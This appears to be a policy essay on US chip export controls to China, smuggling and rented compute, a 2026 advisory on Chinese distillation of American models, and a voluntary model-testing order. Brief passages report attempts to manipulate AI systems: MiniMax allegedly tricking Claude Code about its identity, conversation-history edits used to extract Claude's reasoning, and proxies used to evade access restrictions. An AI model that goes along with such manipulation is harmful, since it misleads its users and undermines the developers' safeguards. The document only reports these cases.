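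Trump's policy on chip sales to China changed several times. His administration stopped H20 sales in April 2025 and allowed them again in July. On 8 December he announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200 and that the government would collect 25 percent of the sales. The H200 has the H100's computing power and better memory. According to Eastland (2025), in *China rejecting Nvidia's H200 chips, pushing for self-reliance*, part of the justification was that the H200 was 18 months behind Nvidia's latest chips.

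The formal rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), took effect on 15 January. Until then, BIS had presumed it would refuse licenses for such chips. Now it would decide case by case, provided the chip had a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The MI325X, made by Nvidia's competitor AMD, falls just below both limits. The chip also had to be on sale in the United States already, so Nvidia had no reason to design another special version for China.

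| Chip | TPP (rounded) | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Legal sale to China |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 15,800 | 3,350 | No, from October 2022 until the 2026 rule |
| H800 | 15,800 | 3,350 | Until October 2023 |
| H20 | 2,400 | 4,000 | Yes, except April to July 2025 |
| H200 | 15,800 | 4,800 | With a license, since January 2026 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,900 | 6,000 | With a license, since January 2026 |
| B200 (Blackwell generation) | 36,000 | 8,000 | No |

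Under the rule, exports of a chip model to China also may not exceed half of what American customers have received, and they may not delay American orders. China can receive 100,000 H200s, for example, only if American customers have received at least 200,000.

### How a shortage slows a developer

An AI developer divides its chips between serving users, running experiments and training its next model. Suppose it has 50,000 chips and needs 20,000 to serve its users, which leaves 30,000 for experiments and training. With only 25,000 chips and the same number of users, it would have 5,000 left, so halving its supply would cut its research chips by five-sixths. If testing an idea takes 1,000 chips for a week, the developer could test five ideas a week instead of thirty. A training run that takes 60 days on 30,000 chips would take about a year on 5,000, so the developer would probably train a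 smaller model instead.

The company could turn users away, but then it would lose income. Publishing the model's weights takes some of the demand off its chips, because other companies can then run the model on their own.

Anthropic's *2028* (2026) gives most weight to the experiments that developers cannot run for lack of chips. Better algorithms let a developer do more with the same chips, but finding them takes many trial runs, so the developer with more chips tends to find more of them. Anthropic expects this advantage to grow as AI models do more of the research.

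A ban on sales works slowly because developers keep the chips they already have. DeepSeek released V3 fourteen months after Washington banned the H800. If the compute used in the largest training runs grows fourfold a year, a developer that can match those runs when its supply stops will have a quarter of the compute it needs after one year and a sixteenth after two. By this rough estimate, an effective ban should noticeably affect a country's models after one to two years, or later if its developers stockpiled chips. A ban on renting should work faster because the chips' owner can cut off access immediately.

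The October 2023 rule should therefore have begun to affect Chinese models by 2025. Chinese developers such as Zhipu do complain of a compute shortage, and Anthropic cites executives at leading Chinese laboratories who blame export controls for it. But the number of months by which Chinese models trail American ones has not clearly grown, and AISI found that it shrank in hacking. So the controls have made compute scarce in China, but it's hard to show that they have delayed Chinese models.

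Chinese chips have not made up the shortfall. Tom's Hardware gives an estimate that SMIC would make 200,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910B processors in 2025, while American companies planned to deploy more than 14 million AI processors. Anthropic cites a forecast that Huawei will produce 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 percent as much in 2027. Representative Moolenaar wrote that some of Huawei's apparent progress depended on a chip from abroad that it had obtained illegally through shell companies, according to Reuters' *US lawmaker demands details on Trump’s decision to sell Nvidia H200 chips*.

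Estimates of the gap between American and Chinese chip output still vary widely. In *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, his testimony to a Senate subcommittee as Anthropic's head of national security, Chhabra (2025) said that the best American-designed chips were about four times as capable as the best Chinese ones and that America's output was probably a hundred times larger. Together, those figures would put China's output, measured in computing power, at 0.25 percent of America's. Five months later, Anthropic cited a forecast for Huawei and Nvidia alone that put the share at about 4 percent, sixteen times as high.

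### Smuggled chips

Prosecutors have described several smuggling networks. In one case, a Texas businessman pleaded guilty after he and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips between October 2024 and May 2025, according to IANS's *US busts China-linked AI chip smuggling ring worth $50 million* (2025). His alleged accomplices relabelled the chips with the invented brand name Sandkyan.

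A larger case involves servers worth about $2.5 billion. Engadget's *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse*, relaying Bloomberg, says that people at the server maker Super Micro allegedly sold them to OBON, a company in Bangkok, and that the servers then went to China. The accused allegedly used a hair dryer to peel the serial-number stickers off the real servers, then stuck them on dummies for inspectors to find. Officials say Nvidia should have noticed that OBON didn't have the 100 megawatts of data centre space the servers needed. Nvidia replied that a start-up's growth plan in a friendly country is no reason for suspicion.

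Court cases cover only the smugglers who get caught. Epoch AI estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million advanced Nvidia chips reached China through 2025 despite the controls, according to The Blaze's *Nvidia scandal gets crazier* (2026). That range is too wide to tell precisely how much compute China has, but even the low figure is above the estimate for Huawei's 2025 output.

The published models may contain evidence too. Will DePue, a former OpenAI employee, says he found traces of training on Blackwell chips in the weights of recent models from DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group. He argues that the random numbers a model starts with form a pattern that depends on the type of chip, and that some of this pattern survives training. The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts* notes that American officials had already made similar accusations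 against DeepSeek and Moonshot. But even if DePue is right, the pattern can't show where the chips were. A Chinese company could have rented them in Malaysia, which was probably legal until recently.

### Rented chips

BIS used to advise that renting out computing power was not an export, because the provider doesn't ship anything to the user, as WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains. Chinese companies rented a great deal of computing power. Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis said in ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, an interview about the AI Diffusion Rule, that Malaysia had been adding around three gigawatts of data centre capacity over a few years, roughly what Meta had worldwide at the start of 2024. He thought much of the Malaysian capacity was for ByteDance and other Chinese companies.

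On 16 November 2026, BIS changed its position, four days after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned during scrutiny of his relationship with a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents computing power to Chinese customers. American authorities suspect Megaspeed of diverting chips to China. The new rule requires a license for any data centre in the world that uses advanced American chips to give Chinese companies access to more than 12 million TPP. Data centres that already do so must get a license within 90 days, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). The rule also requires licenses for chip exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Chips bound for companies headquartered in the United States are exempt, but BIS requires monthly reports on them.

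Twelve million TPP is about 750 H100s or H200s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), which cites TechCrunch. If DeepSeek had rented its chips abroad, this limit would have covered the 2,048 chips used to train V3 but not the 512 used to train R1.

The reactions suggest renting was important. Tencent's president said the rule "sets everyone back in China". The investment bank Jefferies forecast that the new restrictions could cost Nvidia $44 billion to $62 billion in data centre revenue next year, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). By comparison, Nvidia's licensed sales of the H200 and related chips to China were $2.4 billion in the quarter to October, or less than $10 billion a year at that rate. Nvidia expects other customers to buy whatever these data centres can't.

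### How many H200s reached China?

By 11 May 2026, BIS had approved the sale of 879,868 chips to Chinese companies, out of more than 3.4 million that Nvidia and AMD had asked to sell, according to Associated Press' *Treasury Secretary Says No Further Restrictions are Needed for Nvidia Chip Exports* (2026). The total comes from license records that the House Foreign Affairs Committee published on 19 November. Some news reports that month said America had handed China nearly 900,000 Nvidia chips, but the total counts approvals rather than deliveries and includes AMD's MI325X as well as Nvidia's H200.

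In computing power, an H200 equals one H100 and an MI325X equals about 1.3. The approved chips are worth between 880,000 and 1.16 million H100s, depending on how many came from each company. Even the lower figure equals about 390,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell B200s. That would add several times Huawei's yearly output to China's compute.

Far fewer chips seem to have arrived than were approved. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told the committee in July that shipments had begun but were very few, according to Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* (2026). The records are consistent with his statement, since they list some approved orders as not shipped. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) cites Reuters reports that around 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter the mainland, and that several large Chinese internet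 companies had each obtained about 10,000. If those reports are correct, there are probably tens of thousands of licensed H200s in use on the mainland.

The figure of 600,000 H200s for Hong Kong is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. At an assumed price of $25,000 each, they would cost $15 billion, but the $2.4 billion that Nvidia reported would pay for fewer than 100,000. Most of the chips may have left Nvidia after the quarter ended on 25 October or come through other sellers, or the Hong Kong figure may be wrong. Nvidia said on 17 November that it had stopped shipping these chips to China but did not explain why.

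If Epoch AI's estimate is roughly right, smugglers have so far brought more advanced chips into China than licensed sellers have. Washington could still approve more sales. Treasury Secretary Bessent said on 20 November that he did not expect the H200 policy to change, according to International Business Times' *Bessent Says Jensen Huang Never Came Up in Trump's China Talks*.

### What licenses reveal

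Export controls also give Washington information that satellites can't provide. An exporter that wants to sell H200s in China must tell BIS how many it is selling, who is buying them, and how the buyer will keep others from using them. It must also list any remote users from China, Russia and six other places. An independent American laboratory must test samples before the chips leave the country. The monthly reports that BIS introduced in November list the product, quantity, destination and parties for chips going to US-headquartered companies in the five newly restricted countries.

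Congress can get these records too, because the law requires the Commerce Department to hand them over when the chair or senior minority member of the responsible committee asks, according to Office of Rep. Meeks' *House Foreign Affairs Ranking Member Meeks and Warren Invoke Power*. The committee's chair, Brian Mast, used his authority under the same law to publish the H200 figures. The figures were new public evidence of demand, since Nvidia and AMD would hardly have applied to sell 3.4 million chips in six months if Chinese companies were content with Huawei's. The two chipmakers may have asked for more than they expected to get.

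American officials can also visit a buyer to check that the chips are where they should be, though in China they need the government's consent. Prosecutions reveal routes and payments that licenses don't, but only after the shipments have happened. The Texas network's shipments continued until May 2025, and the public learned of them that December.

Export controls give Washington information only about American chips that are sold legally or caught being smuggled. BIS gets no export application when Huawei sells a processor to Alibaba or when a smuggler gets a server into western China. A total ban that pushed Chinese developers towards either source would reduce both their compute and what Washington knows about it. This is a weak argument for allowing some licensed sales, because China would get several hundred thousand H200s and Washington would get a list of customers that doesn't include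 which models they trained.

Washington can get some of the same information without selling to China. The Chip Security Act, a bill that Mast's committee approved in 2026, would require location checks on exported chips (House Foreign Affairs Committee, *Chairman Mast, HFAC Advances Chip Security Act*). Such checks might have shown that the servers did not stay in Thailand.

### Do the controls buy time?

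Anthropic's *2028* describes two possible futures. In one, Washington closes the loopholes for smuggling and renting chips, stops Chinese companies from copying American models, and speeds up the use of AI in democracies, and America leads by 12 to 24 months. In the other, Washington does nothing or relaxes the controls, and Chinese developers catch up or overtake, partly by using American chips. Anthropic thinks a large lead would also make safety talks with China more productive.

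A lead of that size would leave much more room for restraint. A testing rule that delays development by three months uses up almost half of a seven-month lead, but only a sixth of an 18-month one. However, Anthropic's 12 to 24 months is a forecast of what stricter controls could achieve, and the controls so far have not produced a lead close to that long.

Anthropic calls the existing controls "incredibly successful" and says that Chinese developers have stayed close through talent, loopholes and copying. This may be true, but it is hard to disprove, because Anthropic could take a wide gap as evidence that the controls work and a narrow one as evidence that they need tightening. Chhabra's testimony is also hard to test. He told the senators that the question was not whether the controls had been perfect but where America would be without them, which nobody can observe. The rule on renting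 offers a better test. The 90-day period for data centres to get a license ends in February 2027. If BIS refuses most of the licenses and the gap has not widened by the end of 2028, Anthropic's case will look much weaker.

Opponents say the controls strengthen China's chip industry. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* reports this objection but notes that Beijing already wanted self-reliance. Nvidia said in December 2025 that three years of overbroad controls had "fueled America's foreign competitors". The Trump administration partly agreed. David Sacks, then its AI adviser, supported H200 sales to China as a way to take customers from Huawei.

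Within days of Trump's announcement, Sacks said that China had seen through the plan and was rejecting the chips. Beijing later held back large-scale imports. It therefore pursues self-reliance even when it can buy American chips, which counts against the idea that selling it more would end the effort. The controls may still have helped make that effort serious, since losing its supply once gave Beijing good reason not to depend on American chips again. Anthropic points out that China's big chip programmes are older than the controls, but that doesn't show how hard Beijing would have pushed without the controls.

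The controls may also have encouraged open-weight models. In *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026) studied how often developers forked language-model projects, or made their own copies of the code to work on. Around major American policy events, weekly forks rose by 0.143 per Chinese project and by 0.012 per American one. The difference was largest around export controls. Chinese researchers also shifted towards methods that need less compute.

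These numbers are small, since a rise of 0.143 forks a week is one extra fork every seven weeks. Jin and colleagues claim only an association, and China was already promoting open-source software before the controls. Still, the explanation is plausible, because a company that can't count on American chips or services has reason to want a model it can run and change itself. The controls may keep China further behind, but if this explanation is right, they also work against American safety policy by increasing the supply of models whose safeguards anyone can remove.

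Both sides of this dispute have money at stake. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers for customers, and since September 2025 it has refused to serve majority-Chinese-owned companies anywhere in the world, so it loses little if relations get worse. Nvidia wants to sell chips in China, a market Huang valued at $50 billion in 2025. Nvidia has also argued that Huawei's chips are now good enough that Chinese buyers don't need smuggled ones, which is hard to reconcile with its applications to sell so many H200s.

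### Rare earths and the bills in Congress

China can retaliate because it dominates the supply of rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for products such as drones and precision-guided missiles. In 2025 Xi used this dominance to make Trump retreat from tariffs above 100 percent, and the two agreed to a truce under which Beijing would keep exporting rare earths. According to the Bloomberg report, Xi also stopped an American rule that would have restricted many more Chinese companies.

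This was apparently the Affiliates Rule of September 2025. It automatically extended trade restrictions to any company at least half owned by companies on an American blacklist (Swanson, 2025, *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule" For One Year*). Without it, a blacklisted company can often keep buying through a subsidiary. After about six weeks, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) suspended the rule until 9 November 2026.

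Fear of retaliation may also have slowed enforcement. In November 2026 Bessent complained that the Commerce Department had been late to restrict Megaspeed. Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick might have held back to avoid a "blow up" with China, according to ETV Bharat's *Trump Administration Moves To Block China From Indirect Access to American AI* (2026). Beijing promised unspecified countermeasures against the new rule on renting.

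Many members of Congress want to take some of these decisions away from the president. In January 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted 42 to 2 for a bill by Representative Mast that would let Congress review chip sales much as it reviews arms sales. The bill would also ban the sale of Blackwell chips to China for at least two years, according to Bloomberg Government's *House Seeks Say Over AI Chip Sales After Nvidia’s China Win* (2026). Senate proposals would make allies such as the Netherlands and Japan match American limits on chipmaking equipment.

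The House has also passed a bill on remote access. WilmerHale notes that BIS had lobbied for the bill, apparently because it thought it needed a new law to regulate the remote rental of chips. BIS then issued the November rule without such a law, so a data centre operator might be able to challenge the rule in court. Bessent said that month that sales of older Nvidia chips needed no further restrictions. In December congressional leaders nevertheless agreed to add three bills on chips and chipmaking equipment to the annual defence bill.

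## The September 2026 advisory on Chinese copying of American models

On 8 September 2026 three American agencies accused six Chinese companies of training their models on answers from American models. The agencies were the National Security Agency (NSA), the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian networks. If the agencies are right, some Chinese progress depends on American progress, and a rule that slowed American developers would slow China too.

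### What the agencies alleged

The advisory, NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), says the six companies have taken billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024. The agencies think the Chinese government probably knew. These are their main allegations:

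| Company | What it allegedly copied |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Reasoning, legal work, writing and other skills, for R1 and V3 |
| Moonshot | "Significant" data from Claude Fable 5 for Kimi K3, and GPT-4o data for K2 |
| Alibaba | Coding and customer service skills from Claude models and GPT-5, in late 2025 |
| MiniMax | Reasoning and coding from Claude and Gemini models for its M2, in late 2025 |
| StepFun | Coding and agent skills from Claude and GPT-5 models for its Step 4, from late 2025 to early 2026 |
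| Z.ai (Zhipu) | Billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, by mid-2026 |

The American developers forbid this in their terms of use and restrict access from China. To get around the restrictions, the agencies say, Chinese companies send requests through "transfer stations", grey-market services that hide their origin. They also buy premium subscriptions in bulk and share them among their developers. If an American company blocks one route, their software switches to another. MiniMax allegedly even tried to trick Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, into treating itself as a MiniMax product.

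China's Commerce Ministry denied the accusations.

Some details of the advisory don't fit together. It says DeepSeek copied from twelve American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. One of the twelve is GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, seven months after R1. The agencies may mean later updates of DeepSeek's models, but August is also a little late for "mid-2025". The list for Moonshot includes GPT-oss-20b, an open-weight model that OpenAI published for others to use. These problems don't refute the main accusation, which American companies had already made. In February 2026 OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each reported copying campaigns, according to Lawfare, a publication on national security law. Anthropic counted 16 million exchanges with Claude through 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

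### How distillation works

To distil a model (the "teacher"), a developer sends it many questions, collects the answers and throws out the bad ones. The developer then trains its own model (the "student") to give the same answers. At each step of an answer, training makes the student more likely to choose the word the teacher chose.

Answers that include the teacher's reasoning are especially valuable because a student trained on worked solutions can skip much of the trial and error that R1-Zero needed to find its own. A teacher can also grade the student's attempts. None of this requires the teacher's weights, so distillation gets around the security that American companies have built to protect those weights (CNAS, 2026).

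Developers routinely distil their own large models into smaller ones that cost less to run. DeepSeek similarly transferred skills from its reasoning models to V3. The agencies call distillation a "legitimate and useful technique". American developers tolerate it for training smaller, less advanced models, but their terms forbid using it to replicate a leading model without permission, according to The Straits Times' *US House to weigh penalties on AI model copying by Chinese firms*. Breaking those terms is normally a contract matter rather than a crime, though opening accounts under false names may itself be an offence.

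### Who can see the copying

Brookings' *Why Washington fears China's open source AI* describes distillation as hard to tackle because a single request made for that purpose looks like any other. A customer who asks a million programming questions may be copying the model or may need help with a lot of programming.

The pattern of use can give a copier away. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) lists signs from the advisory:

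- an account that runs day and night without the pauses of a human user
- a new subscription that reaches its usage limit almost at once
- many accounts that behave in a coordinated way
- sudden changes in the data that identify a user

These signs appear in the developers' own account records, so OpenAI or Anthropic may know more about this part of China's AI programme than the NSA does. The companies complained seven months before the advisory. In April the White House also accused Chinese entities of industrial-scale distillation and planned to share what it knew with American AI companies, according to ASIS International's *Distillation AI Systems*.

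Each developer sees only its own customers, so a Chinese company that divides its requests among four providers may not look suspicious to any of them. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google began sharing information about suspected copying in spring 2026, and the agencies want cloud providers and resellers to join. Competitors that cooperate risk breaking antitrust law, so the leading labs are asking Congress for legal protection, according to the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*.

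But account records show only which answers a customer received, not what the customer did with them. To establish that Moonshot trained K3 on Fable 5's answers, someone would need a source at Moonshot, an intercepted message or traces in K3 itself. Such traces can mislead. The America First Policy Institute's *China’s Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI* cites instances of DeepSeek identifying itself as an OpenAI service, but a model can learn to do this from the many ChatGPT answers on public web pages. The intelligence agencies could add a lot because they can look for evidence inside China. They may have done so, but the advisory's passages on DeepSeek and Moonshot list models and skills without explaining how the agencies know where the data went.

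### Spoiling the answers and shutting users out

Besides better detection and more sharing, the agencies recommend quietly giving suspected copiers worse output. A developer can shorten the reasoning it shows, vary its style or switch the user to a weaker model. A legitimate customer under suspicion would then pay for poor answers without knowing why. The method may also work badly against actual copiers, since the agencies say Chinese companies already check the quality of what they collect to spot such countermeasures.

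Anthropic announced its own defences in October. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (CTB with Zhou Zhou, 2026) reports that one of them stops users from editing a conversation's history, which had been a way to get Claude to reveal its reasoning.

A blunter approach is to restrict who may use a model. In June 2026 foreign nationals briefly lost access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5, in an attempt to keep the models' abilities in the United States. Such a restriction most affects people who are honest about who they are, including customers in allied countries, because an operator behind a proxy can claim to be American. If the agencies are right about K3, Moonshot quickly got its data from Fable 5 anyway. Fable 5 came out in June and K3 on 16 July.

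### How much of China's progress is copied?

The agencies call distillation the "critical core" of how these companies develop models. They infer this from the scale and sophistication of the distillation campaigns. That evidence shows how much the companies want answers from American models, but it doesn't establish that their own models would be much worse without them.

The House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on China reached a similar conclusion in a joint report of 20 November 2026. Its third finding is that much of China's "apparent progress" rests on abilities extracted from American models, and that American firms help supply Chinese developers with training data. Yeni Safak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems* explains that these firms are data-labelling companies, which prepare examples for models to learn from. Closing fraudulent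 accounts would not stop them from supplying this data.

Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, disagreed in testimony to the Select Committee in April. Chan (2026) argued that distillation doesn't fully explain China's progress and can improve a model only to a limited extent. An analyst quoted by ASIS International said the belief is shaping American policy "whether fully substantiated or not".

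Rough arithmetic supports Chan. If each of the 16 million exchanges that Anthropic counted yielded 1,000 tokens, the total would be 16 billion tokens. DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion, about 900 times as many. Copied answers on that scale can't replace the general training that gives a model most of its knowledge. They matter more at the end of training, when developers use much smaller sets of very good examples to teach a model to reason and follow instructions. K3's timing also supports Chan, since Fable 5 was available only for the last few weeks before K3's release.

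R1-Zero's large gains in mathematics are further evidence that Chinese developers can make progress without worked solutions from a teacher model. But R1-Zero was built on V3, whose training data included answers from OpenAI's models, so even this result may be partly due to American work.

The best test would be to cut off Chinese companies' access to American models and see whether Chinese models fall behind. Anthropic's refusal since 2025 to serve Chinese-owned companies was a poor test because they could still get access through proxies. Its October defences may be a better test, but the Commerce Department restricted rented chips a month later. If the gap grows in 2027, it will be hard to say which measure was responsible.

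On the public evidence, Chinese developers could probably build good models without copying, but it would take them longer. CNAS similarly says that copying brings them faster and larger gains than they would make independently. Any estimate of the delay is a guess, and the agencies' word "core" overstates the evidence.

### If America slowed down

Even a moderate amount of copying weakens the premise that China will not slow down. If American models stopped improving, Chinese developers would have to rely on their own research once they had copied what those models could do. They would slow down somewhat whether or not Beijing wanted them to, though probably by less than the Americans.

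The timing of releases matters as well as the pace of research, because a Chinese company can't query a model that nobody outside the lab can use. A rule requiring two months of testing before release would also keep Chinese companies from copying the new model during those months. This works only if almost nobody gets early access. CNAS notes that once one Chinese developer has acquired an ability, the others can distil it from that developer's model.

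People who want both strict measures against distillation and a slower American pace face a tradeoff. Stopping the copying would lengthen the American lead, which makes restraint safer, but it would also make Chinese developers less dependent on American models, so they would have less reason to slow down when the Americans did.

### Chinese models in American companies

American rules on developers are also limited because Americans already use a lot of Chinese AI. The House committees spent seven months investigating this use. They received classified briefings and questioned Airbnb, the food delivery company DoorDash, and Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor.

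American companies also build on Chinese work, but openly. Airbnb uses Alibaba's models in customer support, DoorDash has deployed several families of Chinese models, and Anysphere built its coding model, Composer 2, on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026) reports that the three companies told the committees they choose models for performance, cost, speed and flexibility. American models can cost up to 30 times as much per token as Chinese ones. Airbnb also complained that closed models offered "limited flexibility", whereas a company can retrain an open-weight model on its own data.

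The most widely cited figures on use come from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models. Uren writes that in August 2026 open-weight models received 60 percent of the tokens in American requests, and that most of these models were Chinese. That puts the Chinese share of American use on the platform between 30 and 60 percent. Rogin and Frankel write in *Washington is mobilizing to deal with the threat of Chinese AI* that Chinese models accounted for close to 60 percent of all tokens on OpenRouter, nearly triple their share in January.

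The House report warns that such data could drastically understate the use of Chinese models, because a company that runs a downloaded model on its own servers doesn't appear in OpenRouter's records. That is true, but the data could also overstate their market share. OpenRouter suits developers who shop around for a cheap model, and its records leave out companies that buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic. The share of tokens also overstates the share of spending. If American tokens cost 30 times as much, Chinese models with 60 percent of the tokens would get less than 5 percent of the spending.

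Nobody knows the true figure, and it would be hard to find out. The committees' chairmen, the Republicans Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, compare Chinese models with telephone network equipment from Huawei and ZTE. Congress eventually funded a $5 billion programme to replace that equipment. Models are harder to trace, because a company can download one, alter it, rename it and sell it inside another product without saying where it came from.

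A law that made American developers test their models before release would not apply to a Chinese model, even one running on a server in Ohio. According to the House report, an American developer found in September that Zhipu's newest open-weight model could build complete cyber exploits about as well as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had judged too dangerous for general release five months earlier. Anyone with a few thousand dollars' worth of compute can remove the Zhipu model's safeguards. In July, K3 could not write the most serious browser exploits, so if the September finding is right, keeping a model like Mythos Preview private provided only months of protection.

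The chairmen conclude that it is no longer safe to assume Chinese models are six months behind in critical areas such as hacking. A five-month gap is only slightly shorter, and it is within AISI's July estimate for hacking.

Uren finds the report vague about the risks to companies that use these models. He says its warning that ordinary security tests may miss problems presumably applies to any AI system. DoorDash told the committees that it treats a model's outputs and proposed actions as untrusted and checks the files for tampering. These precautions protect DoorDash from a badly behaved model but don't stop criminals from downloading and misusing the same model.

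### What the committees recommended

The report makes 12 recommendations. The main ones would:

- ban Chinese models from federal systems and from work on federal contracts
- remove them from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, such as power and water systems
- stop organisations from spending federal cybersecurity grants on them
- impose costs on companies that copy American models illicitly
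- start a national programme for American open-weight models, with public compute, shared testing and federal customers

The ban would extend an order made public in October that excluded DeepSeek from federal civilian systems. The listed bans cover government and critical infrastructure, so Airbnb could presumably keep using Alibaba's models. The Trump administration has considered requiring companies to disclose their use of Chinese models, which would discourage that use without banning it, according to The Standard's *SpaceX's Cursor weighs phasing out Chinese AI models over geopolitical risk*. Disclosure would also make the models' use easier to track, at least for companies that know which models are in the products they buy.

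Publicity may already be having an effect. Anysphere told the committees that it would explore phasing out Chinese models because of "geopolitical risk". But SpaceX, which bought the company in August, develops the competing Grok models, so it also has a commercial reason to switch.

The American government has been slow to penalize copying. Representative Bill Huizenga proposed a bill in April that would have the government identify the copiers and consider sanctions. By mid-October the Commerce Department had not blacklisted any company for distillation. Zhipu has been on the blacklist since January 2025 for other reasons, but it still released the model that worried the chairmen.

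Uren's favourite proposal is the committees' plan to give American open-weight developers lawful access to frontier models for training, which would amount to authorised distillation. Meta, Nvidia and Thinking Machines Lab have all published open-weight models, but he considers them worse than the Chinese ones. OpenAI and Anthropic would probably resist the plan, since they would be helping to train their competitors' models. It would also help Chinese developers, because if an American company distils a frontier model and publishes the result, Moonshot can download it and learn from it without using fraudulent accounts.

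## The June 2026 order on testing models and the cost of regulation at home

In May 2026, concern about competition with China helped delay a presidential order on testing AI models, but only for twelve days. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) recounts that the White House had invited the leaders of five AI companies to a signing ceremony on 21 May. Trump called it off hours beforehand. *Trump says he's postponing signing an executive order on AI* (Binkley, 2026) reports that he told reporters, "We're leading China, we're leading everybody," and that he didn't want to get in the way of that lead. On 2 June he signed a slightly weaker version without a ceremony.

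The order grew out of alarm over Anthropic's Mythos model. In April an early version found thousands of unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. Treasury Secretary Bessent and Jerome Powell, then head of the Federal Reserve, called an urgent meeting to warn Wall Street chief executives, according to CBN's *Trump Signs an Executive Order that Invites Vetting of Top AI Models*.

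China may not have been Trump's main reason for cancelling. A source told Axios that he "just hates regulation" (*Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order*, 2026). Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and David Sacks had all spoken to him the evening before or that morning. Fortune's *Tech billionaires convince Trump to back off AI executive order* (2026) describes the calls as a lobbying effort led by Sacks, who had left the White House two months earlier. Musk publicly denied pressing for the delay, according to PYMNTS. He and Zuckerberg both run companies that develop advanced models, so they had a stake in the outcome whatever China did.

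The cancelled draft was voluntary too. Frazier and Rozenshtein say it deferred so much to the industry that it disclaimed any mandatory authority. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), by a lobbying firm, finds only two notable changes in the signed version. The government's early access to a model fell from a maximum of 90 days to 30 (some in the industry had wanted 14), and the agencies must now also consult the Commerce Secretary. If Trump really feared for the American lead, cutting 60 days from the voluntary review was apparently enough to address his concern.

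### What the order requires

Most of Executive Order 14409 (*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, Federal Register, 2026) is about defending computer systems. It directs agencies to strengthen their own cyber defences, sets up a clearinghouse where government and industry coordinate the search for software flaws, and directs prosecutors to prioritise crimes that involve hacking with AI.

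Section 3 deals with testing. It gave several agencies 60 days to create a classified benchmark of models' hacking ability. The director of the NSA uses this benchmark to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework under which a developer can:

- ask the government whether a model under development is covered
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners"
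- help the government choose the partners who get early access

All the duties in this section fall on government agencies. A developer that ignores the framework breaks no rule, and the order expressly does not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Biden's 2023 order, which Trump rescinded, was stricter. It used the Defense Production Act to make companies share safety test results for their most capable models before release, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Trump Cancels Cybersecurity-Focused AI Executive Order Hours Before Signing* (2026). Trump's order covers hacking but not biological weapons or loss of control.

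In the order, the 30 days come before a model's release to trusted partners, such as operators of critical infrastructure, who get the model before the public. News reports usually describe the 30 days as a period before public release. The order doesn't limit how long the partners can have the model to themselves, so the public could wait much longer than 30 days. Developers sometimes choose a long wait anyway. When Trump signed the order, two months after Anthropic had announced Mythos, the company still allowed only selected organisations to use it.

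Early testing was not new for the largest developers. OpenAI and Anthropic agreed in 2024 to let CAISI test their models, and Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI later made similar agreements, according to The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models*. The White House played down the order on the day of the signing, saying, "We are NOT conducting oversight of all new models."

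It is less clear how free a company is to refuse. In June the government used export controls to effectively take Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 off the market, then worked with the company on their security before they became available again, as Forlini (2026) reports in *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework*. The Defense Department had already labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, which bars defence contractors from using its technology, and Anthropic sued. Another company might well volunteer to avoid similar treatment. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, generally welcomed the order but worried that the NSA director's wide discretion would let the government "weaponize" it against companies like Anthropic. *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (Ropes & Gray, 2026) calls the order voluntary in form but notes how much official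 machinery it creates.

### A rulebook that few people have read

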